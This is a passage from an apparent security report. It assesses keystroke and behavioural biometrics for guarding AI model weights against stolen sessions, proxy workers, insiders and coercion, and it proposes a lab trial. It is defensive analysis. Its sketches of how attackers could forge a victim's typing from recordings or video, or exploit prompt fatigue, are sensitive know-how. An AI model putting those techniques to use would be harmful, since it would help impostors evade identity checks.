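Frank and colleagues suggested that a phone could learn its user's strokes just after a normal login and then watch for a change during the same session. A workstation could do the same after an engineer touches a hardware key. The engineer will usually keep the same keyboard, chair and network connection throughout the session, which removes many of the causes of an outdated template. In the *FETA* swipe recordings, the equal error rate within a session was little more than half the rate between sessions.

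The system cannot check anything until it has learned from five samples of 50 keystrokes, which take five minutes to collect at 3,000 keystrokes an hour and 50 minutes at 300. It also cannot detect a stand-in who was at the keyboard from the start, and it may mistake a switch from writing to debugging for a change of person.

The methods for combining evidence do not depend on touch. A running total can include scores from typing, mouse movement or anything else. A source with no input adds zero, so an hour without typing does not change the total. But the lab should not add typing and mouse scores as if they were independent, because a sore hand or a badly placed chair can affect both.

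Separating human from machine typing may work better at a lab than identifying the typist, because it requires no enrolment. Agents normally act through software, so a stream of generated key presses from an engineer's keyboard would be unusual even where agents do most of the work. Some legitimate tools also generate key presses, including certain dictation programs and text expanders. Lotto and colleagues acknowledged that their recordings did not cover every accessibility tool or every kind of switch between human and machine input. A lab would need to collect examples from the tools its own staff use and run the detector on the workstation, before the network distorts the timings.

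## Who the impostor is at an AI lab

A threat model describes who an attacker is and what they can do. In most phone studies, the attacker is someone holding another person's phone. Georgiev and colleagues, for example, considered someone who knows a stolen PIN or gets hold of an unlocked phone. *A Survey on Behavioral Biometric Authentication on Smartphones* (2018) also covers "insider" attackers, but these are friends and relatives, who still need physical access to the phone.

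*Implicit Sensor-based Authentication of Smartphone Users with Smartwatch* (2017) explicitly assumes that the attacker has the phone and wants information from it or from the cloud services it can reach. The paper also assumes that the phone's sensors are accurate, its authentication software is intact, its connections are secure, and owners do not share their phones. Under these assumptions, an intruder who uses the phone produces behaviour to measure, the system can trust the measurements, and the owner is not helping the intruder.

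Of the people likely to misuse a session at an AI lab, only a colleague at an unlocked machine fits this description well.

### A colleague at an unlocked machine

Security researchers use the term "lunchtime attack" for when someone nearby takes over the session of a user who has left the desk, even briefly. *Thermanator* (2018), a study of stealing passwords from the heat that fingers leave on keys, points out that the attack requires no equipment and no knowledge of the victim.

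An impostor can use an unattended session until the screen locks. *Thermanator* gives the default timeout on Windows as 15 minutes, whereas RAND expects about 60 seconds even at SL1. If each of 200 staff leaves a machine unlocked once a day and stays away for longer than the timeout, a 15-minute setting exposes their sessions for a total of 50 hours a day. A 60-second setting cuts this to 3 hours 20 minutes.

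When a colleague uses the victim's computer, a behavioural system would observe the colleague's typing and pointer movements directly, without network delays or forged input. Most published error rates are for roughly this situation, so re-verification is most likely to work here, especially if the lab has tested its own staff against one another. But the colleague is using the victim's keyboard and settings, may have watched the victim type for months, and can probably finish at least one command before the system raises an alarm.

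De-authentication detects that the authorised person has left and ends the session. An idle keyboard is a poor sign of absence. *Assentication* (2017) lists things people do at their desks without touching a keyboard or mouse, such as reading on paper, talking to a colleague, watching a video or taking a nap. A short timeout interrupts all of these, but *FADEWICH* (2016) observes that a long one gives an attacker more time.

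Researchers have therefore tried to sense the person instead. *Assentication* uses seated posture, and *FADEWICH* uses Wi-Fi sensors around an office. Gangwal, Paliwal and Conti (2023), in *De-authentication using Ambient Light Sensor*, used the light sensor already built into many computers to tell when the user is leaving. They argued that to defeat this, an intruder would have to take the user's place within seconds or manipulate the sensor's readings in real time.

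A lab worried mainly about lunchtime attacks should start with short timeouts and perhaps a departure sensor, because these can lock the workstation before an intruder touches the keyboard, while a behavioural alarm needs 50 keystrokes. Behavioural re-verification would be a second layer, useful when the sensor fails or when someone else has taken the keyboard while the authorised person is still nearby.

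### An intruder with a stolen session token

Someone who has stolen an engineer's session token does not need the engineer's computer. They can send the token to the lab's servers from their own computer, and a script written in advance can look for the weight files and start copying them. The intruder may type nothing during the attack, and anything they do type is on a computer that the lab does not monitor.

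A system on the engineer's workstation would observe only the engineer. If the engineer is typing while the intruder uses the same account from elsewhere, the system will correctly accept the engineer. This could help the intruder if the lab's servers apply a good score to the whole account. A score from one workstation should count only for requests from that workstation.

The formula for detection delay does not apply in this case, because it assumes that the impostor keeps acting. Without input the system makes no decisions, so the impostor can stay indefinitely even if the false-accept rate (FAR) is zero.

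Detection is more likely if the intruder takes remote control of the engineer's machine and works by hand. The workstation then receives the intruder's keystrokes and pointer movements, with timings distorted by the connection, and both the unfamiliar rhythm and the distortion could lower the score. But an intruder with that much control can also paste commands, run a program in the background or give instructions to one of the engineer's AI agents. A typing system would help against careless remote intruders, but a lab should not count on it to stop the others.

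### A state-backed attacker who has studied the victim

A well-resourced attacker can record the victim's behaviour before using the session. Imitation and forgery both work much better with such recordings. The attacker's typing would then fit the victim's template, and the system would probably accept it.

An attacker might collect the recordings through a website that the engineer uses at home, rather than from the engineer's work computer. TypeNet's five enrolment samples total at most 250 keystrokes, or about 80 seconds of typing, no more than a long comment on a web page.

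An impostor might also learn someone's typing rhythm from video. *Thermanator* describes attackers who point a hidden camera at a keyboard to learn a password. At 60 frames a second, a camera can time each key press to within about 17 milliseconds. In tests by Dehling and colleagues, typing recognition still worked fairly well when timings were rounded by about that much, so video might be precise enough, although they did not test this.

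The recordings may not need to match the conditions of the attack exactly, since Gong and colleagues could often fool a system with swipes recorded under different screen settings. Typing varies more between keyboards, and software imitating the engineer would also have to produce plausible timings for commands the engineer never typed. Generators that use statistics from the victim's typing already attempt this.

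Behavioural re-verification would make such an attacker do some extra work, but it would not be a barrier, because a state that can steal a token and plant a program on a workstation has several ways to avoid typing.

### A hired person who lets someone else do the work

The best evidence on stand-ins comes from North Korea's efforts to place IT workers in foreign companies under false identities, mostly to earn money for the government. To make the worker appear to be in the country where the company hired them, a helper there receives the company's laptop, keeps it switched on and lets the worker control it over the internet. A house full of these laptops is called a laptop farm. *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) describes a 2023 raid on a suburban Arizona home that found 90 laptops, arranged to show which belonged to which worker. US authorities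 were still raiding laptop farms in October 2026, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *US raids laptop farms used to funnel $3 million to North Korea*.

Several people may share one job. In *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, McKenzie (2026) followed a new recruit who worked as a "caller" for one group. The group chose her for her spoken English and sent her to interviews and client meetings, while other members did the technical work. A video call with such an employee would confirm that the caller is the person who was interviewed, but not who writes the code.

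Amazon caught one remote worker because their keystrokes arrived too slowly. According to heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*, a staffing agency had filled an administrator's job with someone it believed was in Arizona, and Amazon sent a laptop there. The person typing was actually far from the laptop, so keystrokes took 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers instead of a few dozen, and the laptop's security software raised an alarm. Amazon watched the worker for a few days, examined the job application and ended the arrangement.

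Amazon's software measured the delay on the connection rather than keystroke dynamics, so it did not need a template of anyone's typing. A constant delay leaves the rhythm of typing unchanged, so a behavioural system could accept the worker even though the delay revealed the distance. The delay would not expose a stand-in who lived next door to the employee.

Distance could plausibly explain a delay of that size. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so an extra 80 milliseconds allows for up to 16,000 kilometres of cable, or 8,000 each way if the figure covers a round trip. But congestion can cause longer delays, as it did in the remote-desktop tests by Kuzminykh and colleagues. A lab could use lag as a reason to investigate, as Amazon did, but not as proof.

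Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said, "If we hadn't been looking for North Korean workers, we wouldn't have found him." The worker had no access to relevant data, and Amazon had found no such workers among its direct employees. So the case is evidence that connection lag can expose a proxy worker, but it provides no detection rate.

The number of attempts is growing. IT Pro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* reports that applicants with suspected links to North Korea were increasingly going for AI and machine-learning jobs. DiMolfetta's *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* (2026) reports that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by December 2026, about double its total a year earlier. Most of these people never got a company laptop, so these counts are weak evidence of how many proxy workers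 are already in place.

#### When enrolment records the wrong person

Whether a behavioural system can detect a stand-in depends on when the stand-in starts. If an employee works normally for six months and then hands the job over, the system has a template of the employee but observes someone else. This resembles an ordinary takeover but lasts far longer. Over weeks of work, the system makes thousands of decisions about the stand-in, so even a fairly inaccurate system would have a good chance of noticing the change, unless the two people happen to type alike. However, the employee could help the stand-in imitate them by providing as many recordings of their own behaviour as the stand-in needs.

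If the stand-in does the work from the first day, enrolment creates a template of the stand-in's behaviour under the name of the employee who passed the background check. The system would then accept the stand-in and reject the employee, and improving its accuracy would only make it recognise the stand-in more reliably.

A lab could prevent this by supervising enrolment. Staff would come to an office, show identification and type for long enough to create a template. Someone who had hired a stand-in could still attend in person, but the stand-in's later typing would not match the template. Updates to the template would need the same supervision.

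A lab that had already enrolled its staff remotely could check the enrolment data for signs of sharing. If two people work in shifts under one name, the data might fall into two clusters, one with longer key hold times than the other. But one person using two keyboards could produce the same pattern.

The lab could also compare templates to find one person working under two names. But 200 staff form 19,900 pairs, so a system that wrongly matches 1 per cent of them would produce 199 false matches. A match alone would therefore be very weak evidence, though investigators could narrow the matches down using other data, such as connection lag.

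Laptop farms depend on employers who never expect to see the worker. A lab that allows access to its weights only from machines on its premises would be a much harder target, although contractors and remote staff might still have access to systems that help protect the weights.

### An authorised insider

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). No court has yet tested the allegations at trial.

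According to the criminal complaint, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered confidential research, product plans and dealings with government.

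The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 but was not authorized to enter the room or join its meetings. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) adds that security cameras had recorded him near the room about six times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera inside, and the FBI alleges that it showed him entering and checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that he used a workplace software tool to look up OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, but it does not explain why he might have wanted the recordings.

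The case did not concern model weights. OpenAI, which fired him, said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. In November a judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (3 December 2026) reports that prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody.

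Even if every allegation is true, a perfect identity check would not have flagged the engineer. Hiding a recorder behind a television involves no typing. He made the alleged searches for rooms and calendars himself, through his own access, so the system would have matched his typing to his template and correctly accepted him. Any warning would have had to come from what he looked up and where he went.

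Cases of alleged theft over a network raise the same difficulty. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced the indictment of a Google engineer accused of moving confidential AI files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly involved with AI companies in China. The department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes a later indictment of three engineers over trade secrets from Google and other companies. When engineers take files through their own accounts, their identity is not in doubt, and a typing score can't show whether they should be moving those files.

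Behavioural records might have a small role in a later investigation. An insider could claim that someone else had used the session, and the records might support or weaken that claim. Given the error rates measured on everyday typing, they would be weak evidence either way.

### Coercion

A coerced employee is also an authorised person at their own keyboard. Someone may be threatening to harm their family or to reveal something about them, and that person need not be in the room. The employee might work under that pressure for weeks. Their typing would match the template, apart from any effect fear has on it.

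That effect could be too small to notice. Suppose a system makes one decision a minute and has a false-reject rate (FRR) of 1 per cent. Suppose also that coercion raises the FRR by 3.6 to 5.0 percentage points, as much as everyday conditions did in the study by Tey and colleagues. Half an hour of coerced work would then produce an average of 1.4 to 1.8 rejections instead of 0.3. A system that waits for three rejections in a row would very rarely raise an alarm.

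If fear had a much larger effect, the system might lock the employee out, which would stop the theft but could put the employee in danger. The alarm would also wrongly indicate that someone else was typing, so an analyst who confirmed the employee's identity would probably close the case. A duress code, a second password that appears to work normally but secretly triggers an alert, is more useful because the employee can choose when to send the signal.

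### Can typing reveal stress or bad intent?

Some evidence suggests that typing reflects how people feel. In *Identifying Emotional States Using Keystroke Dynamics*, Epp, Lippold and Mandryk (2011) recorded people's typing during ordinary computer use and periodically asked how they felt. Their best classifiers distinguished high from low levels of six states, including nervousness and tiredness, with 77 to 88 per cent accuracy. The results of Tey and colleagues also fit the idea that a person's condition affects their typing rhythm.

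Nervousness is weak evidence that someone is planning a theft, because it has many other causes. Suppose that on a given day one of a lab's 200 monitored staff is nervous about a theft they are planning, and another 20 are nervous about something else, such as a deadline or a sick child. Suppose also that a detector flags 80 per cent of nervous people and 20 per cent of everyone else.

| Staff | Number | Expected number flagged |
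|---|---|---|
| Nervous about a planned theft | 1 | 0.8 |
| Nervous about something else | 20 | 16 |
| Not nervous | 179 | 35.8 |

The detector flags about 53 people a day, and at most one of them is the thief. Better measurements would not solve this. Even a flawless detector of nervousness would flag 21 people, 20 of them innocent, and the lab could not tell from their typing which one to investigate.

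The thief may also be calm. Someone may type much as usual if a recruiter has convinced them that they are doing the right thing, or if they have been copying files for months and are used to it.

Detecting intent directly would require typing samples from people who were about to steal something and from similar people who were not. A lab has few samples from would-be thieves, if any, and may not know about the ones it has. Researchers could ask volunteers to act out a theft, but volunteers know they won't lose their jobs or go to prison, so a classifier trained on their typing might learn only to detect pretending.

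## What a behavioural score can do in access control

A low score suggests that someone else may be using the session. The lab has to decide whether to log the score, alert an analyst, suspend the session or demand a step-up check, which is a stronger identity check such as touching a hardware security key.

There is little research to guide this choice. *SoK: Continuous Authentication Beyond Error Rates*, a 2025 review by Dehling, Kawelke and Lo Iacono, found that most studies concentrate on features and algorithms, and that researchers had paid too little attention to where a system would be used, which attackers it should stop, how it would fit into existing IT systems and how it should respond to an attack. The costs in the next example are therefore assumptions.

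### What a false alarm costs

Logging a false alarm takes no staff time, but logging cannot stop a theft in progress. Suppose a false alert takes an analyst five minutes to check, touching a security key takes an engineer five seconds, and restoring a suspended session takes 15 minutes. The table shows how many false alarms a lab could tolerate each day if it were willing to lose eight hours of staff time to them. It uses the earlier example of 200 people and 96,000 decisions a day.

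| Response | Time lost per false alarm | Affordable false alarms a day | Highest tolerable FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the session | 15 minutes | 32 | 0.03% |
| Alert an analyst | 5 minutes | 96 | 0.1% |
| Demand a key touch | 5 seconds | 5,760 | 6% |

By this measure, the lab could accept 180 times as many false rejects if each one required a key touch instead of a suspension. But 5,760 prompts a day would interrupt each person about every 17 minutes. Allowing only two unnecessary prompts per person per day would put the maximum false-reject rate (FRR) at about 0.4 per cent, still 12 times the limit for suspensions.

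*GANTouch* (2022) and *Continuous Authentication Using One-class Classifiers and their Fusion* (2017) argue that frequent checks let a continuous system tolerate more errors than a login check. *GANTouch* suggests the average error of around 10 per cent in touch studies may be good enough for civilian use. But frequent checks also give the system more chances to reject the authorised person. At the 9.7 per cent error rate that Ayotte and colleagues measured on everyday typing, each engineer would get about 47 false prompts a day.

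A lab could instead act on the score only when someone requests a sensitive action, such as copying weights or changing permissions. If an engineer made ten such requests a day, a 9.7 per cent FRR would cause about one unnecessary prompt a day. The prompt would add nothing at a lab that already follows RAND's advice to require a touch for sensitive actions, so a low score there would have to trigger something stronger, such as a colleague's approval.

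Letting people with a good score skip the touch would spare engineers most of their prompts, but an intruder whose typing passed would skip the touch too.

Suspending a session is difficult in practice. SecurityInfoWatch's *FIDO Alliance, HID Report Finds Gap Between Enterprise Confidence and Identity Security* (2026) describes a survey of 500 IT and cybersecurity leaders that found persistent failures to revoke access despite widespread confidence in how organisations manage identities. One technical reason, given in the US government's rules for online identity checks, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), is that ending a session with a central login service does not end the sessions it has opened with other services. An access token, which lets software act on someone's behalf, can also stay valid long after that person has left.

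Locking an engineer's screen might leave an intruder's AI agent running. Stopping the agents too would be more effective, but a false alarm could then interrupt hours of legitimate work. A less disruptive option is to block new access to the weights and hold outgoing transfers until the engineer passes a step-up check. This keeps the files inside the lab if the alarm is real, and a false alarm delays the engineer only briefly.

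### Prompts that staff stop reading

With a false rejection rate of 1 per cent, each of the 200 people would get about 1,200 false prompts a year, while only one person would have a session taken over. After hundreds of false prompts, an engineer is likely to touch the key out of habit. If an intruder has remote control of the engineer's machine, that touch could confirm the intruder's session.

Attackers already exploit people's habit of approving login requests. In an authentication fatigue attack, they send someone repeated requests until the person approves one to make the requests stop. *AI-Powered Adaptive Authentication and Behavioral Biometrics*, a guide for businesses, says that Microsoft recorded more than 382,000 such attacks in a year and that 1 per cent of users approve the first request without having tried to log in. If every request had an independent 1 per cent chance of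 approval, an attacker who sent 50 would have about a 39 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. The real figure could be lower, because some people would refuse every time.

Those figures are for notifications that an attacker can send from anywhere. A hardware key is harder to exploit because the request normally has to come through the computer it is plugged into. But a touch shows only that someone touched the key. If an engineer leaves the key plugged in at lunch, a colleague can touch it, so the step-up check should also require a PIN or a fingerprint.

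Temoshok and colleagues recommend that systems make users transfer a code between devices instead of pressing "approve". A prompt could also name the action that needs approval, preferably on a separate device that an intruder on the workstation cannot alter. An engineer is more likely to notice that something is wrong when asked to approve copying a model than when asked to "continue".

Too many prompts can also lead people to evade the controls. A survey by Imprivata, which sells login systems, and the FIDO Alliance found that difficult logins encouraged workarounds among frontline workers (Liang, 2026, *Authentication friction disrupts frontline work, drives security workarounds*). These included sharing credentials and trying to bypass extra login checks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Your frontline workers have a workaround for that MFA prompt*). Frontline work differs from engineering, but engineers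 are probably better at automating their responses to a check that annoys them.

### What other controls prove

The table compares a behavioural score with other controls a lab could use. The last two columns show whether each control would stop someone who uses a stolen session token on another computer, and whether it would stop an authorised insider.

| Control | What a pass shows | Stolen token | Authorised insider |
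|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural score | Recent input resembles the enrolled person's | No | No |
| Hardware key with a PIN | Someone with the key and PIN has just used them | Yes, for actions that require the key | No |
| Device-bound session | The request comes from the computer that logged in | Yes | No |
| Presence sensor | Someone is at the desk | No | No |
| Repeated face or fingerprint check | The enrolled person is at the sensor | Only if the server links the check to the request | No |
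| Two-person approval | Two accounts have agreed to an action | Yes, for actions that require approval | Partly |
| Limit on outgoing data | Nothing about identity | Slows the theft | Slows the theft |

A device-bound session relies on a secret key kept on the engineer's computer, ideally in protected storage. The server requires the computer to prove that it has the key, so someone who copies only the session token cannot use it elsewhere. Temoshok and colleagues describe this technology as emerging. A lab should adopt device-bound sessions first because they address a theft that a typing system cannot detect. Malicious software on the engineer's own computer could still use the session, so sensitive actions also need a physical touch.

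Face and fingerprint checks can be more accurate than typing. *Design, implementation, and assessment of a usable multi-biometric continuous authentication system* (Schiavone, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2019) combined both with keystroke checks at a workstation. But a camera can recognise an engineer who is only reading, so a match does not show that the engineer approved anything. An employee could also sit in front of the camera while someone else controlled the computer remotely.

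Two-person approval is the only control in the table that might stop an authorised insider outright. In Nevo's example of 50 employees, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one would steal the weights but a 26 per cent chance that at least two would, and those two would also have to find each other. This comparison assumes that honest colleagues read what they approve and cannot be tricked.

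Requiring a second person's approval for every action would slow research. Thiergart thought that the extreme separation of information typical of US government insider programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. A lab could reserve two-person approval for copying weights and changing the systems that protect them.

A behavioural score provides useful evidence when an employee lets a stand-in use their login. Temoshok and colleagues warn that when users collude with attackers, "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective". An employee can hand over a key and a PIN in a moment, but a stand-in would need practice or special software to copy the employee's typing. If the lab supervised enrolment, the score could reveal a change of person that checking the key would not. It could also help against a colleague who has learned the PIN, or a remote intruder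 who types by hand.

### How typing compares with NIST's limits

SP 800-63B-4 is the authentication volume of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must follow it for most of their systems, and private companies can choose to. It covers behavioural biometrics both as an optional way to monitor a session and as part of a login.

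For session monitoring, which NIST says is sometimes called continuous authentication, an organisation may look at typing rhythm and signals such as location and device type. If it suspects fraud, it should ask the user to log in again, end the session or notify support staff. NIST sets no maximum error rate for monitoring, but it does not allow signs of fraud, or their absence, to replace any part of a login.

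The rules for using a biometric in a login are much stricter. In tests with zero-effort impostors, the false-match rate (the false-accept rate, or FAR, for a single comparison) must be no more than 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group. The system should wrongly reject the authorised person less than 5 per cent of the time. NIST also recommends testing the system against deliberate impersonation, such as a fake fingerprint, and the system should accept fewer than 7 per cent of those attempts.

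NIST counts keystroke patterns and mouse movements as biometrics, so the same limits apply to them. Published typing systems fall far short:

| Test | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| NIST limit | 0.01% | under 5% |
| Keystroke Verification Challenge winner, strict threshold | 0.1% | 44% |
| Keystroke Verification Challenge winner, looser threshold | 1% | 12% |
| Ayotte and colleagues, about 30 keystrokes of everyday typing | 2% | 76% |

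To get its false rejection rate below 5 per cent, the challenge winner would have to accept between 1 and 3.3 per cent of impostor samples, which is at least 100 times NIST's limit. Combining more typing would reduce the errors only modestly. The winner did much better with individual thresholds, but that result probably wouldn't count because NIST requires a fixed threshold.

BioMoTouch, the thumb-press system, might do better. If its scores for genuine users and impostors follow bell curves of equal width, its equal error rate of 0.27 per cent corresponds to a FAR of about 1 in 22,000 at an FRR of 5 per cent. But Ling and colleagues tested only 23 people, who form 253 pairs, far too few to confirm such a low rate.

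How well a behavioural score resists attack depends on how much help the attacker has. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with phone passwords, attackers' first-attempt success rate was just within NIST's limit when they typed from memory, but about ten times the limit when they had live guidance.

NIST's guidelines require a biometric to be used with a physical device, such as a hardware key. This is partly because the false-match rate does not account for deliberate impersonation, and people can't keep their biometric characteristics secret. A lab that followed the guidelines could check someone again because of their typing score, but could not treat a good score as proof of identity.

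### Secrets in the data

A keystroke log can contain passwords, private messages and unreleased research, so a central log of everything typed by people with access to the weights would be a valuable target for the attackers it is meant to help detect.

The system does not have to store what staff type. Lotto and colleagues designed their detector for machine-made typing so that it calculates hold and flight times on the user's computer and immediately discards the identity of each key. Identifying a person from timings alone may be harder, because systems such as TypeNet also use the key codes. Timings still pose a security risk, since the earlier research on SSH connections showed that the intervals between keystrokes can help an attacker guess a password.

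A stolen template creates a lasting problem because people can't change their typing rhythm as easily as a password. An attacker could test forged typing against the template until it matched. Some methods let an organisation cancel a template and issue a different one, but NIST says their availability is limited. NIST requires organisations to erase biometric samples immediately after using them to update a template.

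NIST also prefers biometric comparison on the user's device, because a single attack on a central system could affect more people. At a lab, however, an intruder who controls the workstation could alter the result. If the comparison happens centrally, NIST requires the system to authenticate the sensor or the device before it collects a sample. This would confirm that the data came from a company laptop, but not that a person was pressing the keys.

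### People whose typing changes

An injured wrist, a tremor or a new medicine can change how someone types. Some people use dictation software or type with one hand. Tey and colleagues argued that keystroke biometrics do not suit everyone, and that this is not visible in an average false rejection rate (FRR). A lab with an acceptable average could still interrupt the same few people every day.

The score could also expose a medical condition. If someone's typing slowly drifts from their template, a manager who can see the scores might guess that the person is ill before that person has told anyone. The lab should keep individual scores from managers and prohibit anyone from using them to judge health, mood or productivity.

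When a biometric is part of a login, NIST requires an alternative that does not use biometrics and an easy way to complain. A lab could apply the same rule to monitoring and let anyone re-verify with a key and PIN at fixed intervals instead. If the lab offered this only to people with a disability, anyone who chose it would reveal that they had one.

The law depends on where staff work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data about behaviour as biometric data if it can identify someone or confirm their identity. It prohibits using such data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer, so a lab would probably need another exception.

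Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers eye scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the hand or face. An employer must give written notice and get a signed release before collecting fingerprints, and employees can sue if it does not. The Act does not list typing rhythm, so a keystroke system carries fewer legal obligations in Illinois than a repeated fingerprint check. California, where several leading AI companies are based, includes keystroke patterns that can identify a person in its legal definition of biometric information.

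### A trial for a lab

A trial should count the takeovers that the lab's other controls miss and the score stops in time, because an error rate alone would not be enough to judge whether the system is worth having.

The lab could recruit 120 engineers, including as many as possible of those with weight access, and divide them into 60 pairs. Participation would be voluntary, with no penalty for refusing. The trial would last six months to test how well the templates keep up with changes in typing, which Subash and colleagues identified as a weakness of current systems. That would also allow time for new keyboards, minor injuries and perhaps a real incident.

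In the first month, the system would enrol everyone during their normal work, after a supervised session to confirm their identity. The lab would then set the threshold using only that month's data. For the next two months, the system would record its decisions but not act on them, so the lab could count false alarms without changing how people worked. In the last three months, low scores would trigger real prompts.

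During those three months, one person in each pair would try to take over the other's session by sitting down at the unlocked machine, by controlling it remotely by hand, and by using software to forge the partner's typing from recordings. Each impostor would try to copy a dummy file or change a permission on a test system with no real weights. Impostors would earn a bonus for succeeding, and the analysts would not know when to expect an attack. Short screen locks, device-bound sessions and hardware keys with PINs would stay on throughout.

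Ten pairs of staff could also test the stand-in case. In each pair, one partner would secretly do some of the other's work for a week. Ten pairs would be too few to measure the detection rate precisely, but enough to reveal a system that usually misses the stand-in.

The lab should record:

- how many takeovers only the score stopped before the impostor reached the goal;
- the delay before each alarm, including cases in which no alarm came;
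- the number of unnecessary prompts each person received;
- how often staff approved planted prompts that they should have refused, at the start and end of the live period.

An evaluation should also record the longest period for which each impostor went undetected. *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018) calls this the false acceptance worst-case interval. In its example of a ten-minute test, one impostor goes undetected for at most one minute at a time, and another for up to four. An average error rate could hide this difference, which matters because four minutes might be long enough to copy a file.

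The lab should decide in advance which results would count against the system. If the score alone stopped at most one of the 60 takeovers at unlocked machines, the lab could be 95 per cent confident that the score would stop fewer than about 8 per cent of similar attacks, which would hardly justify collecting everyone's typing. If the score stopped 20 of the 60, the true rate would probably lie between 22 and 47 per cent, and the lab could weigh that benefit against the interruptions.

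The lab should also abandon automatic prompts if more than a tenth of staff average over two unnecessary prompts a day, or if the share of planted prompts that staff approve clearly rises. The second result would mean that the system was making staff easier to fool.
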